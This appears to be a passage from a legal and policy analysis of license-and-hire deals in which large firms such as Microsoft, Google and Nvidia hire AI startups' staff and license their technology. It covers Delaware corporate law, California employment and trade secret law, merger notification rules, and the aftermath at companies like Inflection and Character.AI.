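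*Revlon* may not apply to these deals even in an ordinary corporation. It requires a board to seek the best price when the board sells control of the company or breaks it up, and a nonexclusive license formally does neither.

### Who gets the money

In a merger, holders of the same class of stock normally receive the same amount per share. Hutchinson points out that in a license-and-hire deal the gains often go mainly to the founders and engineers the buyer hires, while other stockholders receive less than they would from a full acquisition. How the board divides the price between the license fee and pay can shift large sums from one group to the other.

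*Trados* (2013) is the leading case on such divisions. Investors in the translation-software company Trados held preferred stock, which entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred holders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing. Without the bonus plan, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. Most of the directors either shared in the bonuses as managers or had ties to the preferred investors.

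Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that the directors owed their duty to the common stockholders, since preferred holders' special rights are contractual, and that the board had made no real effort to treat the common stockholders fairly. The directors still won because they proved that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. The company had no realistic prospect of growing enough to pay off the preferred holders' claim, so the common stockholders had lost nothing.

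A board that approves a license-and-hire deal faces the same kind of suit if its members receive jobs or represent investors with a first claim on the fee. The case helps a mission guardian much less. The court measured fairness by what the stock was worth, and a trustee's special shares or a golden share may have no economic value. Even if a guardian had standing to sue over the division of the price, a finding of unfairness would lead to a payment, which would not bring the researchers or the technology back under the guardian's influence.

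### The Groq lawsuit

Stockholders have seldom brought these questions to court, partly because buyers pay to avoid lawsuits. According to Hutchinson, Inflection's investors gave up their right to sue when they were repaid with Microsoft's money. A suit over a much larger deal may finally produce a ruling.

On December 24, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion in a deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) describe the deal as a nonexclusive license to Groq's chip technology combined with the hiring of many key employees, including the chief executive and the president. They also quote a description of Nvidia as getting "all of Groq's assets".

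Two former Groq engineers who had held its stock sued in the Court of Chancery in October 2026. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* summarizes their claim that the directors and a former officer improperly handed over the technology and the workforce without a stockholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price. The missing vote corresponds to section 271, and the missing process to *Revlon*. Kwon's (2026) *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실* also lists Nvidia as a defendant and describes a dispute over how the money was divided. The engineers allege that about $17 billion went to Groq as a license fee, which created a tax bill, while about $3 billion in Nvidia stock went to certain executives and employees. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought considerable value to the company, its investors and its staff.

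The facts favor the plaintiffs more than those of most such deals would. The alleged license fee alone was more than twice the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued all of Groq three months earlier. Kwon reports that 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia equipment built on technology Groq developed. A company that switches from designing a chip to buying it has changed its business about as much as the drum maker in *Katz* did. But the license is nonexclusive and Groq still exists. The high price may also hurt the claim for damages, because the defendants can argue that stockholders did very well.

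Such claims tend to fail if the plaintiff cannot trace a financial loss to the license. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by a stockholder who alleged that insiders had taken intellectual property out of a licensing deal before a merger and later licensed it to their own startup. The change to the license came after the parties had fixed the merger price, and the stockholder had not shown that the change materially affected what investors received (O'Connell and Ennis, 2026, *CHP III, L.P. v. Cravatt*).

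The Groq engineers sued more than nine months after the deal, so if they win, they will most likely get money. A ruling that such a license needs a vote would still matter to mission-protecting structures, because future buyers would have to seek stockholders' approval in advance. That would help guardians only if they or their allies held enough voting stock to block a deal. Otherwise investors would decide, and they might welcome the license fee.

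### Contracts that bind a board

Guardians can avoid some of this uncertainty by getting a right to approve licenses. The safest place for this right is the charter, but adding it to an existing charter requires a stockholder vote. A company can instead sign a contract with a stockholder, promising not to take certain actions without that stockholder's consent. For several months in 2024, it was doubtful whether Delaware law allowed such contracts.

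The doubt came from a suit against the investment bank Moelis & Company. A contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, required his approval for a range of corporate actions and obliged the board to recommend his choices for a majority of the seats, according to the law firm Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held these terms invalid because, under section 141(a) of the corporate statute, a private contract cannot take management decisions away from the board.

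The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. A company may now promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's consent, as long as the charter could lawfully contain the same terms. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that the section also covers older contracts, except in lawsuits that were already pending or finished.

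In January 2026 Delaware's supreme court reversed the *Moelis* ruling without deciding whether the founder's contractual rights violated section 141(a). As Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, a court can strike down a void contract term at any time, but a voidable one may survive if the challenger waits too long. The court found that the founder's rights were at most voidable because they would have been lawful in a charter, and the plaintiff had waited nine years to challenge them. The court restated the rule in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, a later dispute over similar approval rights.

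A foundation or trust that holds even one share could therefore sign an agreement giving it a veto over any license of the company's model weights. The agreement would need the board's approval but no stockholder vote. Investors can use the same section. A cloud provider that bought stock in a lab could ask the lab to promise not to restrict the provider's access to future models, and the board might agree if the lab were short of computing capacity. Directors must still honor their duties to the company when they sign such contracts.

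### Who must approve each event

Default law protects stockholders most in a merger. The Delaware Code requires the merger agreement to state what they will receive for their shares. In a suit over Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, the Court of Chancery read the statute to require the board to approve an essentially complete agreement and stockholders to receive a copy or summary of it, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Requires Compliance With DGCL Provisions*. The legislature has since relaxed some of these formalities. A board that grants a nonexclusive license has no comparable duty to tell stockholders how it will divide the proceeds.

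The table shows the default rules for a Delaware company, whether or not it is a PBC, when its charter and contracts add nothing to the statute. Under these rules, guardians have no separate right to approve any of these events. Anthropic's charter, other special arrangements, and the antitrust authorities' power to review mergers can change the answers.

| Event | Board | Stockholders |
|---|---|---|
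| Merger in which another company acquires the lab | Must approve the agreement | Majority of the outstanding voting stock |
| Sale of all or substantially all assets | Must approve | Majority of the outstanding voting stock, except for some sales of collateral |
| Exclusive license of the main technology | Must approve, as a major transaction | Unsettled; a vote is needed if a court treats the license as a sale or lease of substantially all assets |
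| Nonexclusive license | Must approve, unless it has authorized officers to grant the license | Probably no vote, even if the founders leave at the same time; the Groq suit may test this |
| Mass resignation | No approval needed, though the company must agree to any waiver of its claims against the staff or their new employer | No vote |

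## What employment, trade secret and merger law do about mass hiring

Corporate law gives nobody a vote on a mass resignation. A lab that wants to prevent one, or to get compensation from the rival that hires its staff, has to rely on its employment contracts, trade secret law or the antitrust authorities.

### Why a California lab cannot hold its staff by contract

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California law governs most of their employment contracts. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. This rules out noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after they leave.

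In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce even a narrow restraint on a former employee. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had promised not to work for certain clients for 18 months after leaving, but could otherwise practice as he liked. Federal courts had allowed narrow restraints of this type, but the California court held that only the legislature could make exceptions to the state's ban on noncompete agreements. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A founder who sells her company can therefore make the buyer an enforceable promise not to compete with it, but a researcher cannot make the same promise to an employer.

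The legislature has since gone further. Since January 2024, employees have been able to sue an employer that tries to enforce a void noncompete, even one signed in another state, and employers break the law by including one in a contract. For contracts signed from 2026, another statute bans most terms that make workers repay money if they quit. Employers may still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but only if the worker leaves within two years.

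A promise not to recruit former colleagues is not much more likely to be enforced. A California appeals court struck one down in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), although the employees in that case were professional recruiters, so the promise restricted them in doing their own work.

A lab could try to keep its researchers by hiring them on fixed-term contracts. California courts can forbid a person with unusual talents to work for anyone else until such a contract ends, which is how film studios once kept their stars. But AI researchers normally work at will, meaning they can leave whenever they like, and a lab that insisted on fixed terms would have trouble recruiting against rivals that did not.

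In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, issued a rule banning nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. This made little difference to labs in California, where noncompetes were already void.

An enforceable noncompete would make a lab's staff less valuable to a rival, which would strengthen the lab's bargaining position in the earlier example. It would also make it harder for researchers to leave if the lab abandoned its mission.

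### What a departing leader may not do

Officers owe their company a duty of loyalty while they hold office, and Delaware law governs that duty for a Delaware corporation even if everyone works in California. In *Science Accessories v. Summagraphics* (1980), Delaware's supreme court held that employees may plan a competing business before they resign, provided they commit no unfair acts against their employer. An officer may therefore talk to a rival and negotiate her own job there without telling her company right away.

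*Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966) is an example of unlawful recruiting. The president of a law publisher secretly agreed to run a new division for a competitor. While still in office, he told the competitor which employees to hire and what they earned, and he misled his superiors about the risk of losing staff. The California Supreme Court held that he breached his duty to the publisher and that the competitor was also liable because it knowingly cooperated.

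An officer has much more freedom to recruit after resigning. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the same court held that hiring a competitor's at-will employees is not unlawful in itself. The former employer must show that the recruiter did something independently wrongful. The two lawyers in that case had, among other things, destroyed their firm's computer files as they left.

The law forbids a chief executive to organize a walkout while still at the company, but hardly restricts one who resigns before recruiting the staff. Dismissing a chief executive also releases him immediately from most of his duties to the company. He must still keep its secrets, but he can recruit its researchers. Even a company with a strong case will usually get only damages, because courts do not order people back to work.

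### What trade secret law protects

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, unpublished code, training data and internal documents qualify easily, but a researcher's general skill does not. Specific facts that a researcher remembers, including which approaches failed, can qualify, but the owner has to identify them and prove that the new employer obtained or used them.

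Some American courts have blocked employees from changing jobs on the theory that they would inevitably disclose secrets in a similar role. California rejects that theory. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids judges to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows.

Waymo's suit against Uber shows the limits of even a strong trade secret case. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016 to start a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that summer. Waymo, the Google project's successor, sued in 2017. Uber settled a few days into the trial in 2018, giving Waymo stock worth about $245 million and promising not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Waymo had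 a record of the downloads, a single central figure and a buyer that had paid for his company, yet the engineers who had followed Levandowski did not have to return.

xAI had much less to go on when it sued OpenAI in September 2025 over engineers and other staff who had changed sides. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. xAI, she wrote in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but to eight employees who left at about the same time.

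xAI tried again with a narrower story about one engineer, Xuechen Li. OpenAI had asked him to give a presentation on a past project while he was still at xAI, and his slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes and which methods had worked best. The first slide bore the words "confidential material". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, dated June 15, 2026, Judge Lin found this insufficient. Asking candidates about their work is a routine part of hiring. The interviewers might never have seen the label, or might have taken it to refer to Li's own agreement to keep the recruitment confidential. She added that a company does not acquire a secret, for the purposes of the act, by passively receiving it. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret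 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If the ruling stands, a lab can hire a rival's specialists one after another and ask each what they worked on, as long as it does not encourage them to bring secrets. If xAI had got further, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it learned. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, this is likely to be among the hardest questions in such cases. Unlike a stolen circuit diagram, which may be recognizable in the finished product, a stolen training method mostly shows up as a better model, which a competitor could have reached in other ways.

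Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is going better for the plaintiff so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that former employees used its information to help develop OpenAI's hardware and to question Apple staff in job interviews, and that they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. In August, Apple named at least 11 more people it suspected of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. In October, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some records early. OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. None of this settles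 whether the allegations are true, but Apple, unlike xAI, has alleged a pattern of conduct after the employees joined OpenAI.

### How a license-and-hire deal removes the protection

A rival that hires a whole team without a deal runs two legal risks. Employees may bring files with them, and the team's leader may have organized the departure while still in office. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays to remove both risks. The license gives the buyer the owner's consent to use its trade secrets, which makes that use lawful, and a waiver releases claims over the hiring. Microsoft paid Inflection $30 million for such a waiver.

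The company is waiving claims that could be unusually strong, because the founders often settle the team's future with the buyer while they still run the company. That is close to what the publisher's president did in *Bancroft-Whitney*. Directors who answer to mission guardians could refuse to sign the waiver, and the buyer would have to choose between facing a lawsuit and recruiting more slowly and carefully.

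If the guardians refuse the deal, the researchers may still leave lawfully, and the company would then have neither its staff nor the fee. Guardians would gain most from refusing when the rival badly needs the weights and code, and least when the team could rebuild them within months.

How the parties label the money also matters. Fridman points out that Microsoft could have assigned more of its $650 million to the agreement not to sue and less to the license, since Inflection's investors would not care what the payment was called. She raises this as a problem for antitrust enforcers, but a guardian whose veto covers licenses and does not mention waivers has the same problem.

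### When a deal must be notified

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large acquisitions of stock or assets, and then to wait up to 30 days before closing. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The best-known license-and-hire deals have been several times larger than that, so the need for notification depends on whether the buyer has acquired stock or assets.

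On a plain reading of merger law, a company that hires away a startup's staff has not acquired the startup, because it buys no shares and a job offer does not transfer an asset. The antitrust agencies do treat an exclusive license as an acquisition, because the owner gives up its own right to the technology, but they do not normally treat a nonexclusive license as one.

Under the agencies' 2017 guidelines on intellectual property, a license that the parties call nonexclusive still counts as exclusive if it is exclusive in practice. If a startup abandons its product after the deal, the agencies could argue that the license is exclusive because only the buyer is using the technology. The FTC may also disregard a structure designed to avoid notification, as it did when Canon bought a medical equipment business from Toshiba in 2016. An intermediary company had bought all the voting shares for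 $900, while Canon paid $6 billion for a single nonvoting share. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle the case, less than a thousandth of the purchase price.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the parties had to notify the antitrust agencies beforehand, and the agencies can sue after a deal has closed. Without that notice, though, they may learn of the deal only after the researchers have changed employers.

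### Fridman's case for treating know-how as an asset

Fridman argues that the agencies could require notification of license-and-hire deals without new legislation. In her account, the buyer acquires the startup's know-how and business information through the employees it hires.

Her main evidence comes from divestiture orders, which require merging companies to sell part of their business to keep a market competitive. These orders have listed know-how, goodwill and technical information among the assets for sale. She reasons that if one company can sell such things, another can acquire them. She also cites an informal FTC opinion from 1990 that treated a purchase of only intangible assets, including customer lists, trade secrets and know-how, as covered by the act.

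The size of the payments supports her argument. According to public figures, most AI licensing deals are worth between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and the largest up-front fee for a major drug license was $240 million as of 2018. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a license that anyone else could have bought. The AI figures come from deals for training data, as Fridman notes, so they are only a rough guide to what a model should cost. Still, a buyer seems unlikely to pay so much for technology alone while hiring nearly everyone who understood it.

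The divestiture orders support Fridman's argument less than they appear to, because they generally transfer know-how as part of a working business, with its contracts, equipment and customers, and the seller has agreed to help. A company can promise not to obstruct a buyer's recruiting, but it cannot make its staff accept the buyer's offers. Fridman's other precedent, a 2015 appeals court decision upholding an FTC rule on drug patents, concerned exclusive licenses under which the patent owner kept a limited right to manufacture. Those licenses differ considerably from one that leaves the owner free to do anything. The court also relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

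Critics of Fridman's approach say that competition is supposed to raise workers' pay. Fridman answers that reviewing a hire does not mean banning it, and she would not have the agencies examine every hire. She suggests looking at how much money changed hands, what share of the staff moved, who remained, and whether the buyer took over the startup's original business.

Her proposal depends on a payment to the company. She does not argue that a rival would be making an acquisition if it hired a lab's entire staff and paid the lab nothing. Guardians who refused a license fee on principle might therefore push the rival toward hiring the staff without paying the lab, the one route that would go unreviewed even under an expanded merger law.

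### What the regulators have done

In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the substance of Microsoft's arrangements with Inflection and decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired at least part of Inflection's business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal after finding it unlikely to reduce competition substantially. Inflection's chatbot had few British users.

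The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position and Inflection had announced a move into a different business. But the deal was too small to meet the European Union's thresholds. The Commission had hoped to examine it anyway at the request of seven member states, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in another case that states could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. Germany's authority took a similar view of the deal but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had no substantial operations there. Microsoft kept the team even though all three authorities agreed with Fridman's basic point.

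American agencies have moved more slowly. The FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 and, by Fridman's account, had published no findings by May 2026. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a television interviewer that the agency was beginning to examine such deals to make sure they were not attempts to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In March the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that his staff had gotten better at learning of the deals early. He acknowledged that the companies believe they need not file, and that completed deals can be difficult to unwind.

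The Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says, citing the *New York Times*, that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the transaction. The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $20 million a year. The license fee was $17 billion, so the fine alone would not deter such deals. A ruling that they require notification would matter more, because later buyers would have to wait before closing.

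That ruling is not certain, because enforcers would have to show that Nvidia's deal with Groq worked as a merger even though control of Groq never formally changed hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC is known to have challenged a license-and-hire deal in court.

### Why a lawful deal can still end a mission

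These laws don't take a lab's purpose into account. Trade secret law protects the owner's property, and the owner may sell access to it. Merger law protects competition. If a large developer hired the staff of a small safety-focused lab and dropped the lab's safeguards, an authority could find that the market remained competitive and clear the deal without considering the safeguards.

Merger law can apply to a lab that has no customers. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, notes in a September 2026 article that section 7 concerns future competition, and that a federal appeals court accepted in 2023 that companies can compete in research before they have products to sell. An authority might therefore protect a young lab because it is a possible competitor. Siegel Singh argues that leaving these deals unexamined reduces safety by making technology less varied. That is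 plausible, though she gives no evidence. An authority could consider safety most directly as part of a product's quality, if customers chose between models partly on safety and the deal would weaken that competition.

The one practical benefit of notification for guardians would be time. A month's wait would let a board look for another buyer, negotiate conditions or persuade some of the researchers to stay.

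Antitrust law can also hinder a company's mission. In a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. If two leading labs agreed to do this today, antitrust authorities would have stronger grounds to object than they had when Inflection's staff went to Microsoft.

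## What happened to AI companies whose staff and technology left

Inflection AI is the most direct test available, because it was a public benefit corporation when Microsoft hired nearly all its staff in March 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded it two years earlier to build a personal AI for consumers. In *An Inflection point*, the post announcing the release of their chatbot, Pi, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) said they had chosen to be a public benefit corporation because AI called for a safety-first approach. The company's stated purpose was to use AI to improve human well-being and productivity while "working for the common good". The founders called the corporate form a modest step, and Inflection is not known to have added a trust, a golden share or a profit cap.

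### The terms of the Inflection deal

By early 2024, Inflection had expensive technology and few users. It had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, at a valuation of $4 billion, and it trained its own models on what it described as one of the world's largest computing clusters. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the fullest official account of the deal, the Competition and Markets Authority found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many competing chatbots but had failed to hold or much increase its audience. Inflection had only begun to develop a second business, selling its models to other companies.

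Microsoft announced the hiring on March 19. Suleyman became head of its new consumer AI division and Simonyan the division's chief scientist, and most of Inflection's other employees went with them. Microsoft also signed four agreements with Inflection. One was a nonexclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date. In another, Inflection and its equity holders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and promised that some of the engineers it had just hired would provide Inflection with technical support during a transition period. Inflection still owned its models and its chatbot, but it needed its former employees' help to run them.

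The authority removed the sums from the published decision. The familiar figures of $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver come from an unnamed person quoted in a Bloomberg story that Daily Maverick (2024) carried. Another unnamed source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including staff pay. According to the same article, Suleyman's Microsoft stock vests over ten years, which gives him a strong reason to stay.

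Microsoft told the authority that it had not wanted to buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users and brand. It said it took the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. That supports Hutchinson's view that such a buyer pays mainly for people and legal safety.

Several groups had to agree. Each employee accepted or refused an individual offer, and Microsoft stressed that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. Inflection's equity holders had to sign the waiver, so investors could object. The directors' role is less clear, because Inflection has published no account of how they voted. According to one person the authority interviewed, Suleyman wanted to do something that is left blank in the published decision, and Inflection then decided that the deal was the right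 course. Suleyman, a founder, was negotiating his own job, and Hoffman, another founder, sat on the boards of both companies, so Inflection would have had trouble finding many disinterested people to approve the deal.

Inflection's investors recovered their money with a small gain. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports that investors in the first major round were to get 1.5 times their investment, that those in the $1.3 billion round were to get 1.1 times, and that both groups kept their shares. If everyone in the $1.3 billion round was paid at that rate, their share came to $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, says Inflection would make up the difference with cash it already had. The payout therefore took much of the money Inflection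 could have used to replace the staff it lost.

### What remained of Inflection and its purpose

Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement. The company asked its cloud provider, CoreWeave, for a partial refund and began offering its models to businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing capacity, and it let users export their conversations so they could move to another chatbot.

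Inflection has since returned to consumer products. In July 2026, it announced an updated Pi and a new product, Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers (Inflection AI, 2026). The press release describes Inflection as a public benefit corporation whose mission is to use AI to improve human well-being and productivity, nearly the same wording as in 2023. Pi now runs on "custom fine-tuned models", which suggests the company adapts existing models and no longer trains leading ones from scratch.

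Inflection kept its legal form and a smaller business that still pursues something close to the founders' idea. But the team that had been building its most advanced models now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation. The team may have kept the founders' convictions. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people, but nobody outside Microsoft can hold the company to that aim.

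Inflection's public benefit purpose played no visible part in the deal. The parties cited to the authority the team's ambitions, its need for Microsoft's financial resources, and the remaining company's wish to focus on business customers. The purpose was so broad that a board could easily have defended the deal under it, for example by arguing that Pi's creators would reach far more people at Microsoft. Only stockholders could have challenged that argument in court, and they were being repaid.

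We can learn little from Inflection's case about a PBC board that wants to refuse such a deal. PBC status would have protected Inflection's directors if they had turned Microsoft down, but there is no sign that they wanted to. Users were hard to win and training models was getting more expensive, so refusing might also have left the company without its team or Microsoft's money.

### Six other companies

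The payment figures for Adept, Character.AI, Scale AI and Windsurf come from Innovest, a newsletter on startup investing. The figure for Amazon's payment for Covariant comes from press accounts of a whistleblower's complaint. Character.AI has two rows in the table because two buyers hired its leaders, two years apart.

| Company and its business | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Who left | Form of the deal | What became of the company |
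|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, AI agents for office software | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Chief executive and most of the staff | License and hiring | A few employees stayed to manage the licensing business |
| Character.AI, companion chatbots | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and dozens of staff | Nonexclusive license and hiring | Bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Covariant, AI for warehouse robots | Amazon, August 2024 | About $400 million | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Nonexclusive license and hiring | Went on serving customers under new management |
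| Scale AI, data labeling | Meta, June 2025 | About $14 billion | Chief executive and some other leaders | Purchase of a large minority stake | Lost Google and OpenAI as customers and cut 14% of its remaining staff |
| Windsurf, coding tools | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive and a group of engineers | Nonexclusive license and hiring | Cognition bought the rest within days |
| Groq, chips for running AI models | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive, president and 150 to 200 engineers | Nonexclusive license and hiring | Still exists, but plans to deploy Nvidia equipment |
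| Character.AI | Disney, September to December 2026 | $20 million for the license | New chief executive and much of the technical team | Hiring, then a nonexclusive license through bankruptcy court | Another buyer is to take over the chatbot service |

None of the companies is known to have trained a leading model with new staff afterward. This fits the prediction that a company that loses its team keeps only the value of what the team had already built. Windsurf kept the most value because it had a working product and paying business customers, but Innovest reports that Cognition paid only a small fraction of the $3 billion OpenAI had earlier offered for the whole company.

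Windsurf's sale to Cognition almost didn't happen. *Windsurf's Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* (Dotan and Newcomer, 2025) reports that Windsurf employees approached two other AI startups over the weekend after the Google deal, and that both chief executives declined to discuss a purchase. If Cognition had also declined, Windsurf might have become a much weaker company within weeks. Its board had little time to look for an alternative, and buyers in these deals value speed. The Windsurf team was working at Google within days.

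Companies in trouble are more likely to accept such deals, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the deals did. Innovest judges that Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were all starting to struggle before their deals, so their later decline might have happened anyway.

The deals of 2025 are better evidence because the companies were in stronger positions. OpenAI had wanted to buy Windsurf, Groq's deal was priced well above its latest valuation, and Scale's customers included the leading AI labs. All three companies changed course or lost business soon after their deals. But Scale's customers left more because of Meta's stake than because of the chief executive's departure.

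These cases are weak tests of mission protection because Inflection is the only one of the seven companies known to have had any of the structures described earlier, and it had the weakest one. The reported prices are also uncertain, since most come from reporters' unnamed sources and a single total may combine a license fee, a payment to investors and the new employees' pay.

### Character.AI after its founders left

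Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI in 2021. Its app let users talk to chatbots that played characters, most of them created by other users. In 2023 the venture capital firm a16z led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1 billion. In August 2024 both founders returned to Google with dozens of colleagues, and Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a nonexclusive license.

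Character.AI's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. A few days later, about a hundred employees questioned him closely about the company's future at a staff retreat in Napa, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). By 2025 the company had about 70 people and belonged to its employees, AiNews' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* reports. It no longer had outside investors pressing for a return, which is one aim of a mission-protecting structure, but it still lacked the money and people to keep going.

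The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The cost of running the service, the lawsuits over harm to minors, and the loss of its founders all contributed to its failure, and their effects are hard to separate.

Character.AI was losing money heavily before Google's deal, so the deal cannot have caused those earlier losses. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. In 2024, the year the founders left, Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Between January and August 2026, computing and pay together still cost about $9.5 million a month, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

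**Lawsuits.** In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that his intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot led him to kill himself. He had died that February, six months before the founders left, so the harm in the best-known case also came before the deal. Other families sued too, and the company agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. By then it had barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which protected them but reduced its audience. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs for the bankruptcy but acknowledged that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

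**The founders' departure.** The deal's contribution is harder to measure. Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted models that other developers had released for anyone to download. Adams presented this as a way to save money, and the company might have had to do the same even if its original researchers had stayed. Many employees resigned because they doubted the company would last, and losing its founders must have added to those doubts. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, concedes that safety problems existed before the deal, but argues that losing the company's best people made them harder to solve.

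The company constantly needed new money to cover its running costs, and the lawsuits made that need more urgent. Google's deal took away the people most likely to attract investors or build something cheaper. On this reading, the deal removed the company's best chance of recovery but did not put it in danger.

Disney then repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer, and much of his technical team followed. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that Disney signed a transition services agreement with Character.AI on September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. The license came next, and the proposed court order would approve it and the services agreement as one "integrated transaction". Delaware's corporate courts may or may not treat license-and-hire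 deals the same way.

Disney's $20 million is for a nonexclusive, perpetual license. Google paid more than a hundred times as much, $2.7 billion, in its 2024 licensing deal. The two licenses may not cover the same technology, AI models lose value quickly, and buyers pay less in a bankruptcy. But a difference that large is hard to explain unless most of Google's money was for hiring the founders and their colleagues and satisfying the investors they left behind. Siegler notes that Shazeer, Google's main recruit, left for OpenAI in June 2026, after less than two years.

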